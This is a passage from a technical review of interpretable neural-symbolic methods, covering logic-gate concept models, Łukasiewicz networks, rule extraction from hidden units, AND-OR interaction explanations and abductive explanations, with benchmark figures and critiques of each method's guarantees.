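| Budding yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Car evaluation | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Splitting lost less on every dataset except Covertype, where another neural network computes the true-or-false inputs and the exactness proof doesn't apply. The rule sets were also compact. On a diabetes survey, the model reached an F1 score of 0.861 with about 28 rules, while a decision tree reached 0.871 with 31,394 branches.

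The remaining loss comes mostly from the connection between the two layers. The OR units receive graded values from the AND units, and their output can depend on the exact values. In one example, two AND units output −0.52 (false) and 0.54 (true), and the OR unit outputs 0.17 (true). When the AND outputs are rounded to −1 and 1, the same OR unit outputs −0.70 (false). Baugh and colleagues found that splitting the OR units as well did worse than a simple cut-off. The time needed to split an AND unit grows exponentially with its number of inputs.

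*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses product logic and gives the weights a more direct meaning. A weight of 0.8 in an AND unit is the model's estimated probability that the concept is necessary, and a negative weight refers to the concept's absence. In the paper's example, a unit has weights of 0.80 for ball, −0.65 for green and 0.15 for heavy. After training, a procedure sets one weight at a time to 0 or ±1, whichever gives the smaller error on the training data, so this unit might become "a ball that is not green". Further steps adjust the remaining parameters and delete weights that don't help. Each rule keeps a probability that it is right when its conditions hold, because relevant facts may be missing from the data.

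On finished games of tic-tac-toe, the network recovered exactly the eight winning lines and classified every board correctly. In a preliminary test, another run was also perfectly accurate, but instead of the two diagonals it learned the rule that × wins if a diagonal has no ○. Only the first set of rules matches how people state the rules of the game.

### Rules below a weighted sum

The main competitor in these tests was the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), an older network with similar AND and OR units. It ends in a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the rules for each class. RRL was also perfect on tic-tac-toe, but it used 314 rules on average. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, Perreault and colleagues report an F1 score of 80.31% with 2,855 rules for RRL, and 65.38% with 69 rules for their neural logic network. RRL's score is ten points higher than that of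 XGBoost, a strong black-box method, which is surprising enough to treat the comparison with caution. On another task with 15 known rules, RRL scored 95.26% without recovering any of them, while the neural logic network recovered about half and scored 79.22%. Perreault and colleagues suspect that RRL's actual decision rule is in the linear layer.

The same question arises for a concept bottleneck model with logic gates. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026), in *LogicCBMs*, insert a layer of gates between the concept encoder and a linear label predictor. Each gate unit receives two concept values and computes soft versions of all 16 possible true-or-false functions of two inputs. These include "exactly one of the two" (XOR), which becomes a + b − 2ab. The unit learns 16 weights that add up to 1, one for each function. The gates train together with the rest of the model, on the usual joint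 objective. These are the validation accuracies in per cent:

| | CUB (birds) | AwA2 (animals) | CIFAR-100 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor | 75.20 | 88.81 | 55.39 |
| Multilayer predictor | 72.63 | 89.15 | 65.00 |
| LogicCBM, 16 functions | 81.13 | 90.04 | 68.46 |
| LogicCBM, 8 functions | 63.32 | 86.39 | 59.45 |

The gates clearly help, but the choice of functions matters. The version with eight functions, which keeps AND, OR and NOT but has no XOR or implication, performs much worse on the bird dataset than the model without gates.

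It is less clear whether the gates make the model a set of rules, because a class score is still a weighted sum of many gate outputs. In one of the published bird examples, the two leading gates have weights of only 0.162 and 0.149, so neither determines the class alone. Vemuri and colleagues also found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs. The linear layer can apparently use whatever combinations it is given, so it is risky to read any one of them as a fact about the species.

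A gate unit may not act as a single gate, because its output is the largest of the 16 weighted results. If AND has a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4, AND determines the output when both concepts are true, and OR determines it when only one is. One function's name fully describes the unit only if that function has almost all the weight.

The evidence is stronger when the gates determine the class directly. Vemuri and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes from three known rules, such as "either a sphere or a cone but not both", and used the gate outputs as class labels. The model recovered each rule and made no errors, while the Deep Concept Reasoner misclassified between 0.4% and 1.7% of the pictures.

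### Integer weights and exact formulas

Unlike the other versions, Łukasiewicz logic has connectives that an ordinary unit can compute exactly. Suppose a unit clips its output to the range from 0 to 1 and gives bed a weight of 1 and stove a weight of −1. With a bias of 0, it computes max(0, bed − stove), which is the Łukasiewicz version of bed ∧ ¬stove. For the values 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.80, as in the table above. With a bias of 1, the same unit computes bed ∨ ¬stove.

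*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, September 2026), a single-author preprint, builds on this correspondence. The method pushes all weights towards −1, 0 or 1 during training and then reads a formula from the network unit by unit. Leandro claims that this formula is an exact reading of the network.

The claim holds only if every unit has the bias that makes it an AND or an OR, which integer weights alone don't ensure. For example, a unit with three inputs, three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is true if at least two inputs are true. For units that fail the condition, the method searches for the closest combination of simpler units, and the result may be approximate. The preprint also adds connections that skip a layer and proves that the units where they rejoin the network always compute an AND or an OR, but the proof doesn't cover the units inside the skipped layer.

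Leandro counts only one formula from the experiments on six datasets as fully exact. The formula, ¬(body shape ∨ jacket colour), comes from MONK-3, an artificial task about robots. The trial that produced it reached 97.2% accuracy. The weights became integers in all ten trials, but the mean accuracy was 71.4%. The inputs were separate true-or-false values for each shape and colour, and the printed formula doesn't specify which shape or colour it refers to, so a reader couldn't apply it to a robot.

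A second formula, for heart disease, uses five medical variables and reportedly classifies 85.0% of the test patients correctly. Leandro attributes it to one trial of a particular training method, but the results table lists a mean of 60.0% for that method on this dataset, with no variation across its ten trials. Both figures can't be right if they describe the same trials. Elsewhere, the preprint also presents the heart formula as exact, which conflicts with the statement that MONK-3 gave the only exact formula.

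Even a correct formula of this kind must be read carefully when its inputs are graded. If three conditions are each true to degree 0.7, the Łukasiewicz AND gives 0.1, so a patient who meets all three fairly well hardly satisfies the rule. Someone who reads "and" in the everyday sense would expect a higher value.

### What the names in a rule refer to

All these guarantees cover only the steps after the concept values are computed. If its stove unit actually detects tiles, the memory reasoner can pass the check "never a bedroom with a stove" and still label a room with a stove and wooden walls a bedroom. Neural logic networks and Łukasiewicz networks mostly avoid this problem because their inputs are columns in a table, such as blood pressure or the squares of a game board. For the same reason, their results provide little evidence about images.

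Higher accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are right, and a measure designed to assess them can mislead. Vemuri and colleagues report higher "concept alignment" for their model than for the plain model on the bird data (0.928 against 0.862). This is the average similarity between the concept values of photographs of the same class, and it doesn't compare those values with the concept labels. Two photographs of one species can show different attributes, for instance because a leaf hides the legs in one. A model that leaks the species into its concept values would give the two photographs more similar values and therefore score higher.

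## Rules from the hidden units of a trained network

Most trained networks have no concept layer, so their hidden units have no names. Several methods still extract rules from such networks in three steps. They turn the units' activations into true-or-false values, learn rules that predict the label from those values, and name the units. For a room classifier, the rule "bedroom if unit 12 is on and unit 40 is off" might become "bedroom if there is a bed and no stove" once the units are named. The rule can predict the network's output accurately before anyone names the units, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right.

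### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into two groups. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit a decision tree or a set of rules to the pairs, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1995. Decompositional methods use the weights to work out which input values switch each unit on, then substitute the results layer by layer until only input features remain.

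The decompositional search quickly becomes too large as a unit's inputs increase. A unit with 10 true-or-false inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 512 has about 10¹⁵⁴. According to Geng and colleagues, even recent methods with better search strategies typically handle only very small networks. The psi network keeps its truth tables small by removing most connections during training, which is impossible for a network that is already trained.

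Pedagogical methods avoid this search, but their rules refer to the input features. Such rules work for a hospital record with a column for age, but for a photograph they would describe the brightness of individual pixels, which explains nothing to a reader. Methods for images and text therefore build their rules from hidden units and try to find out what each unit responds to.

### Naming a unit by overlap

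In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units in image networks. They assembled a collection of photographs in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials and other concepts, and they added colour labels by computer. A unit in a convolutional layer produces a map with one activation for each position in the image. The method enlarges this map to the size of the photograph and counts the unit as active only where its activation is among its highest 0.5% across the collection.

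It then scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the ratio of shared to total area, which the later study of 512 units also used. It names the unit after the concept with the highest IoU if that score exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off is stricter than it seems, because the 0.5% rule limits how high the score can go. If beds cover 5% of all pixels and every active pixel of a unit lies on a bed, the IoU is only 0.1, because the unit is inactive on nine tenths of the bed area. A low score can therefore mean that the unit responds to other things or to only a small part of the concept.

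Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the names. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether the name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic names for units that people had found interpretable, and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic names, because the collection had few suitable names for simple colours and textures.

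### From single concepts to formulas

A single concept is often too broad or too narrow. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore describe each unit with a logical formula. One unit in their scene classifier gets the formula (water OR river) AND NOT blue. With invented numbers and a unit active on 100 pixels, the scores might develop like this:

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Shared with the unit | In at least one | IoU |
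|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| water OR river | 240 | 85 | 255 | 0.33 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 140 | 80 | 160 | 0.50 |

Adding "river" brings in 40 pixels, and the unit is active on 25 of them. Excluding blue pixels removes 100 pixels, and the unit is active on only 5 of them. The score rises because the exclusion removes little of the overlap and a lot of the area where the unit is inactive.

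Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts to combine, which gives billions of possible formulas with just three concepts. They used beam search, which follows a few promising candidates and drops the rest. The search starts with the best single concepts, joins each to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length. In the example, the search can build the final formula from "water" only if it keeps "water" in the first round.

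They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is expected, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the data. But longer formulas can also correct a misleading name. One unit was named "bullring", but its ten-concept formula showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

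Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic. A meaningful formula can combine concepts whose names have little in common. For example, cradle OR autobus OR fire escape describes a unit that detects vertical rails, which had no label in the image collection.

They also examined a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here the concepts were mostly words. The formula for one unit shows a crude shortcut. The unit is active when "man" occurs in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushes the network towards "contradiction".

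Another unit in that network shows that a high IoU doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation. Its formula is true if the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". The formula's IoU is 0.586, far above the scores of the image units. But most sentence pairs satisfy the formula, so it would match any unit that is active most of the time. Mu and Andreas label the unit's function "unclear".

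### Below the highest activations

Network Dissection and the original compositional method treat 99.5% of an image unit's activations as "off", although the next layer receives all of them. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and search for a formula for each. A clustering algorithm sets the boundaries, and each formula is limited to three concepts. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per unit from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

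One unit responds to streets in all its activation ranges, and to more specific street scenes as the activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues considered all five ranges and judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the highest activations. Both figures depend on personal judgement, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many units with a clear name fit that name only at their highest activations.

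The lowest range often has no specific meaning. In 93% of the units, it had a generic formula such as black OR blue OR grey. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula throughout networks that had never been trained, so the search evidently returns such formulas when there is nothing to find. Yet the lowest range had the highest mean IoU (0.27, against 0.09 for the highest range). Scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and a score needs a baseline, such as the result for an untrained network, to count as evidence for a name.

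### Better searches and larger vocabularies

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, replaced it with a search that always finds the permitted formula with the highest IoU. For each unfinished formula, the search calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that the formula could reach with more concepts. The search can safely discard any formula whose upper limit is below another formula's lower limit. The limits are easy to calculate for pixels with only one label. Most of the uncertainty comes from pixels with several labels, such as one that is both "table" and "white".

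They tested the method on 50 units with formulas of up to three concepts. It took about as long as the original beam search, roughly 1.6 hours per unit on the largest set of concepts. On that set, beam search had missed the optimal formula for 9% of the units in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. The improvements in score were small. In the first network, the mean IoU of the affected units rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

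Some corrections change the meaning of a formula without changing its score. For one unit, beam search returned (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room, which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. No image contains a ball pit in a dining room, so the data do not support this. The new search returned (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit, which has the same IoU but excludes only flowers in dining rooms. The data give no basis for choosing between formulas that differ only on combinations that never occur, as with the unseen rows of a truth table.

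The guarantee applies only to the overlap with a given set of labelled images and does not cover what the unit does on other images. Solver-based explanations, in contrast, prove something about the network's output.

The other constraint is the list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user write any list and uses a second neural network, a segmentation model, to mark the concepts in the images. It can therefore examine networks for which nobody has labelled suitable images. For a bird classifier, formulas based on labelled indoor and street scenes included "pool table" and "car", while the new method could use parts, colours and species of birds. In a study with 100 participants, its formulas were rated 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for formulas from the labelled scenes.

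The authors tested one scene classifier with both kinds of labels. The average scores were similar, but the names often differed. In the highest activation range, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. A unit's name is the best match on a particular list of concepts, so it can also change when the user extends the list. One unit had the formula "trade name, brand name, brand, marquee" until the authors added concepts for shops and shop windows, which fitted its activations better.

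### Learning rules over hidden units

To explain a prediction, a method has to combine the units into a rule. NeSyFOLD, a framework by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, does this for convolutional networks. It reduces each activation map in the last convolutional layer to one number and compares it with a threshold based on that unit's mean and standard deviation. A rule learner then turns the resulting true-or-false values into default rules with exceptions, such as "bedroom if unit 12 is on, unless unit 40 is on". NeSyFOLD names the units using labelled image regions. The rules replace the layers after the last convolutional layer, and the combined model runs them to make predictions. A version for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, changes the network it explains by adding a sparse layer of concept units and training it before extracting the rules.

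NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, can build rules from any layer. For each class, it looks for units that are more active on members of the class than on other inputs. It gives each unit the threshold t with the highest purity:

purity = share of the class at or above t + share of all other inputs below t

If a unit is on for 90% of bedrooms and off for 80% of other rooms, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The maximum is 2, and a unit that is on equally often for both classes scores about 1. The method keeps the units with the highest purity and records which of them are on for each training example of the class. As with the entropy network, it turns each distinct combination into an AND clause and joins the clauses with OR. A decision tree then shortens the resulting rule.

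Geng and colleagues compared the method with CGXplain, an earlier decompositional method, on four small tasks. Fidelity and accuracy are in per cent, and a clause is one AND within the formula:

| | Fidelity, NeuroLogic | Accuracy, NeuroLogic | Clauses, NeuroLogic | Fidelity, CGXplain | Clauses, CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial data) | 90.3 | 89.6 | 10.8 | 92.4 | 3.6 |
| Estrogen receptor status | 92.7 | 92.8 | 5.8 | 94.7 | 5.9 |
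| Breast tumour type | 92.0 | 90.7 | 3.6 | 89.1 | 5.2 |
| Telescope signals | 90.8 | 84.6 | 6.0 | 91.5 | 7.4 |

NeuroLogic's clauses were shorter on all four tasks, and it ran faster. But its fidelity was higher on only one, the tumour task, where the figures are hard to interpret because only 8.7% of the tumours belong to the rarer type. A rule that always predicts the common type would be 91.3% accurate, slightly better than NeuroLogic. The XOR result is also weak, since NeuroLogic used almost eleven clauses and the correct rule needs only two.

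Geng and colleagues then applied the method to a version of DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The rules from the first of its six layers were 38.92% accurate, and those from the last layer were 80.58% accurate, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%. The last layer's rules had 114 clauses in total for the four emotions, with an average of between four and six conditions per clause.

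Equal accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of the tweets could make their mistakes on different tweets and so disagree on nearly 39% of all tweets. The last layer works so well because each of its selected units almost identifies an emotion by itself (their average purity is about 1.8). A rule over such units describes the final step of the computation but explains little about how the model recognised sadness.

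The method names the units by hiding individual words and checking which ones make a clause false when hidden. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depends on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Hiding words gives better evidence than overlap because it measures the effect of changing the input. But when Geng and colleagues used the words themselves to detect sad tweets, the F1 score was only 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing emotion dictionary. These figures aren't directly comparable with the accuracy for all four emotions, but they suggest that the units respond to much more than the words that name them.

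### Rules evolved to imitate a network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) returns to the pedagogical approach. It ignores the hidden units and writes rules over the input features, which avoids the naming problem but limits the method to data with readable columns. It evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations by recombining and altering their rules. The rule sets that agree most often with the network are most likely to survive. An optional second objective favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

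The authors tested this on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They report the number of conditions in a rule set, but not the number of rules. With the second objective, the average number of conditions ranged from 1.5 to 13.9. Without it, the average ranged from 38.6 to 196.8, and the longer rule sets were often no more accurate.

Agreement with the network guides the evolution, but the published tables give only the accuracy on the true diagnoses. Kodavanti and colleagues emphasise that the rules are often more accurate than the network on patients with unusually high or low values. In one breast cancer test, the short rules were right for 92.5% of these patients and the network for 75.9%. This higher accuracy is an advantage if the rules are used as a classifier. But the rules can only be right more often by giving different answers from the network, so they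 fail to explain its answers for at least 16.6% of these patients.

The method can also replace the original data with random inputs and the network's outputs for them. The resulting rules were less accurate in most tests. The authors suggest that random inputs often fall in regions where the network had little training data and its outputs are unreliable. A rule that reproduces those outputs may describe the network better, even though it classifies patients less accurately.

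### Does the network use the unit for that concept?

An IoU score shows that a unit is active where a concept appears. It doesn't show that the concept causes the activation, or that the activation affects the answer. Similarly, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations can detect information in the layer without showing how the network uses it.

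A unit's activation may be caused by something that usually appears with the concept. A unit named "plane" might depend on the surrounding sky. To test this, La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in the image except the regions described by a formula, and compared the unit's activations before and after. A similarity of 1 would mean no change. For formulas based on the highest activations, the average was 0.57, so the surroundings, or the act of hiding them, made a considerable difference. The generic formulas for the lowest activation range scored 0.64, possibly because they cover so much of the image that little remains to hide.

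Even a unit that responds to beds may have no influence on the label "bedroom". Its outgoing weights could be close to zero, or they could affect only other labels. A rule learner wouldn't detect this. NeuroLogic selects units by how well they separate the classes, so it can select one that has no effect on the label, and the rule will still have high fidelity if that unit is on for most bedrooms.

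An experiment by Bau and colleagues gives some support to naming individual units. They rotated the 256 axes of a layer at random, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Random directions in the latent space therefore match concepts less well than the original axes, which training seems to favour. But the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so a network can evidently give the same outputs with far fewer units that match a concept.

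Mu and Andreas offer more direct evidence. The units they studied feed into the output layer, so the weights show which labels each unit supports. They inserted words into sentences and patches into photographs to activate particular units, and report that the predictions changed predictably. If a unit's name lets someone cause errors on purpose, it must describe something the network uses. But a pasted patch activates many units at once, and any of them could have changed the prediction. To isolate one unit's effect, a researcher has to switch off only that unit.

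They also found that the scene classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, the correlation was negative (−0.60) because the units that were easiest to describe had learned misleading shortcuts. This makes the names useful for finding faults, but a correlation cannot show that a particular unit caused the errors.

NeSyFOLD avoids part of the objection by replacing the later layers with its rules. The prediction then depends only on the units in the rules. But the combined model may give different answers from the original network.

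## Logical explanations with a mathematical guarantee

A rule learned from hidden units has a measured fidelity, but a reader cannot tell in advance which photographs it will fail on. Two other kinds of explanation come with a proof. AND-OR interactions split the score behind one prediction into contributions from combinations of input parts, and these contributions provably always add up to the score. An abductive explanation is a set of input values proven to fix the prediction, whatever the other input values are. Both refer only to the input and the output, so neither requires naming hidden units.

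### Splitting a score into interactions

Quanshi Zhang and his co-authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed AND-OR interactions in more than 30 papers, according to *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The method divides one input into n variables, such as patches of a photograph or words of a sentence. It then masks some of them, for instance by painting the patches in an average colour, and records the network's score for the correct label. This score is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that label. There are 2ⁿ ways to mask the input, including masking nothing.

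Suppose a photograph has two variables, a bed and a lamp, and the network gives these scores for "bedroom":

| Visible | Score | Effect of the AND interaction |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | |
| bed | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| bed and lamp | 3 | 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

If the bed and the lamp contributed separately, the two together would score 1.5. The actual score is 3, so the interaction between them has an effect of 1.5, and the three effects add up to the actual score.

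For any set S of variables, the effect is an alternating sum of scores:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), added up over all subsets T of S.

Here v(T) is the score when only the variables in T are visible, and |T| is the number of variables in T. The full set S gets a plus sign, subsets with one variable fewer get a minus sign, subsets with two fewer get a plus sign, and so on. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in S.

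Under the main theorem, the universal matching property, the network's score on any masked version of the input equals the score of the fully masked input plus the effects of all sets whose variables are all visible. This holds exactly for all 2ⁿ versions because each effect is defined as what remains of a score after subtracting the effects of all smaller subsets, so adding the effects back recovers the score.

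An OR interaction contributes its effect when at least one of its variables is visible. Ren and colleagues give the example of two spotted regions on a dog, either of which is enough to reveal the speckled coat. Suppose the score is 0 with both regions masked and 1 otherwise. Describing this takes three AND interactions, with effects of 1, 1 and −1, but only one OR interaction, with an effect of 1. The formula for an OR interaction is the same alternating sum as for an AND interaction with the opposite sign, and it uses the scores with the variables in T masked instead of visible.

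To use both kinds, the method splits every score v into an AND part, 0.5v + γ, and an OR part, 0.5v − γ. It chooses a γ for each masked version to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the match holds with these learned values. Different choices of γ match the scores equally well, so which interactions a reader sees depends on the search for short explanations.

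### What the matching theorem leaves open

Universal matching holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, so it isn't evidence of anything specific to neural networks. One example is a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its ten variables is visible and 0 otherwise. Its AND effects reproduce all 1,024 outputs exactly, but none of the 1,023 effects is zero, and the largest has a size of 512 although the outputs never exceed 1. Such an explanation is less informative than the plain description of the function. The informative claim is that most of the effects are close to zero for trained networks.

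In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested this on image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of 3D shapes. They used ten variables per input (2,048 possible interactions), or nine for the 3D shapes. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was larger than 2% of the average difference in score between the complete input and the fully masked one. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, and this number changed little with model size.

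They then kept only the 100 interactions with the strongest effects, added a constant, and compared the result with the network's scores on all masked versions. The coefficient of determination (R²) was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, where 1 is a perfect match, so the typical error was about 5% of the standard deviation of the scores. This is a substantial result, since 100 numbers approximate 1,024 scores, but a list of 100 weighted combinations is still a long explanation to read.

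Two papers prove that the number of salient interactions must be small if the network meets certain conditions. Ren and colleagues cite a theorem with three:

- The network has no interactions of very high order.
- Its average confidence falls as more variables are masked.
- This fall is gradual (at most polynomial).

The number of salient interactions then grows at most like n^ξ rather than 2ⁿ, with measured values of ξ between 1.9 and 2.2. The first condition assumes part of the conclusion. The theorem also does not specify a constant factor, so it does not give a definite number for ten variables.

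Zhang and colleagues need only two conditions, which they call monotonicity and smoothness. Monotonicity requires the average score over all masked versions with exactly k visible variables to rise with k. Smoothness requires that the average's rate of increase not change abruptly. The odd-or-even function violates both conditions, because its average jumps between 0 and 1. They report that most inputs satisfy both conditions in the models they tested.

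However, averages can hide interactions, because two second-order effects of 5 and −5 cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide their bound by a factor η, the share of the effects that survives cancellation. With a total effect of 1 and a salience threshold of 0.02, the bound is 200 interactions if η is 0.25 and 1,000 if η is 0.05. The researchers measured η rather than deriving it from the two conditions, and found means of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. Measuring η requires computing all the interactions, after which one could count the salient ones directly. The evidence for sparsity is therefore mainly experimental.

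### The choice of masks and variables

The effects depend on what replaces a masked variable. If blurring the bed instead of painting over it raised the network's score for the lamp alone from 0.5 to 1, the interaction between bed and lamp would shrink from 1.5 to 1, and neither value would be the correct one. Cheng and colleagues use the average colour for images and a special mask token for text. Zhang and colleagues replace features in an early layer of the image classifiers, substitute a fixed embedding for the words, and move the masked parts of a 3D shape to its centre. Training may have included few inputs like these, so the network's scores for them can be erratic.

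The choice of variables matters just as much, because it can make the explanation of the same network look more complex. Suppose a designer treats the left and right halves of the bed as separate variables, and the network recognises a bed only when both are visible. The first-order effect of the bed then becomes a second-order interaction between the two halves, and the bed's interaction with the lamp becomes third-order.

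Computing time limits the number of variables. For the image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divided the feature map into 25 blocks and used only the ten with the highest average activation, since using all 25 would require more than 33 million masked versions per image. The other 15 blocks stayed visible, so the explanation covers only changes to the chosen ten. For text, they selected the words and phrases by hand. An R² of 0.997 applies only to the network's behaviour under these changes, not to a new photograph.

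### Does the network use these interactions?

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the standard objection that a simpler model used to explain a network may give the same outputs but reach them in a different way. They cite Rudin, who warned against inaccurate post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions, and a study by Ghassemi and colleagues of failures in healthcare. They reply that four properties together make interactions faithful. The first two are matching and sparsity. The other two are that the same interactions recur across different inputs and that each interaction consistently supports the same class.

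Later experiments give some support to the claim about recurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The 100 most frequent salient interactions between nine parts of the face covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average image. The figure was 68.7% for motorbikes in the 3D dataset. Pairs of language models also shared many interactions, especially those of first and second order.

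None of this fully answers the objection, because the method computes every interaction from outputs alone. Two networks that gave the same scores on all masked versions would have identical interactions, even if one were a lookup table. Shared interactions between two language models show that their outputs respond similarly to missing words. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They describe interactions as patterns of the whole network that need not correspond to particular units, and concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models".

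*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an unintended test. It gave language models multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the case studies, 60–80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. An interaction counted as unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one question about animals that do not lay eggs, the effect of the combination "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, while the effect of "lay, eggs" barely changed.

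Qin and colleagues conclude that the models have an instability that doesn't show in their answers. The method may cause some of this instability. A fourth-order effect is an alternating sum of 16 scores, so if each score shifts by 0.1 in a random direction, the effect typically shifts by about 0.4. Higher-order effects combine more scores and should be less stable, which is what Qin and colleagues found. The results fit both interpretations, and in either case an explanation extracted under one wording of a prompt may not apply to another wording.

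Interactions are better justified as a way to study how a network's outputs change during training, because this use does not depend on what happens inside the network. Ren and colleagues found that untrained networks have mainly medium-order interactions. Training first removes these and strengthens low-order ones, then gradually adds higher-order ones. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between training and test error starts to grow, which is a sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of an image dataset and found that more than 70% of the first-order effects in one also appeared in the other, compared with about 33% of the sixth-order effects.

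### Assigning relevance to a logical query

Given a list of interactions, the reader must still work out the answer to a particular question, such as whether the lamp matters without the bed. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) let the reader write these questions as logical formulas, which they call queries. Their method also splits a prediction into one term for each set of features. It can compute the terms by masking or by tracing the score backwards through the network. The relevance of a query is the sum of the terms for all sets in which the query is true.

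With the effects from the bedroom example as terms, four queries give these results:

| Query | Sets in which it is true | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| bed ∧ lamp | {bed, lamp} | 1.5 |
| bed ∧ ¬lamp | {bed} | 1 |
| bed | {bed}, {bed, lamp} | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| bed ∨ lamp | {bed}, {lamp}, {bed, lamp} | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

The query bed ∧ ¬lamp measures how much of this photograph's score comes from the bed without the lamp's contribution. It does not refer to a room without a lamp.

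Schnake and colleagues give the example "That was not bad", which a model correctly rates as positive. An ordinary relevance method marks both "not" and "bad" as important. Their method gives high relevance to not ∧ bad and low relevance to either word without the other, so the model treats the two words as a phrase. For a network that recognises facial expressions, the mouth without the eyes was more relevant than the mouth and eyes together.

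AND and OR together cannot express every logical relationship, whereas AND and NOT can. Using only AND and OR therefore limits the questions that a reader can ask directly, but the universal matching property still holds because interactions can have negative effects.

A query with high relevance isn't necessarily a good explanation. When all terms are positive, the loosest query gets the highest value, as bed ∨ lamp does in the table. Schnake and colleagues therefore also search for the query whose truth values across the sets best match the pattern of the terms. The result still has the weaknesses of the underlying terms, including their dependence on how the method masks features.

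### Input values that force a prediction

An abductive explanation concerns a network's decision rather than its score. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old, and whom a network diagnoses with flu. If the network would diagnose flu in every patient who sneezes and has a headache, whatever their weight and age, these two symptoms explain the diagnosis.

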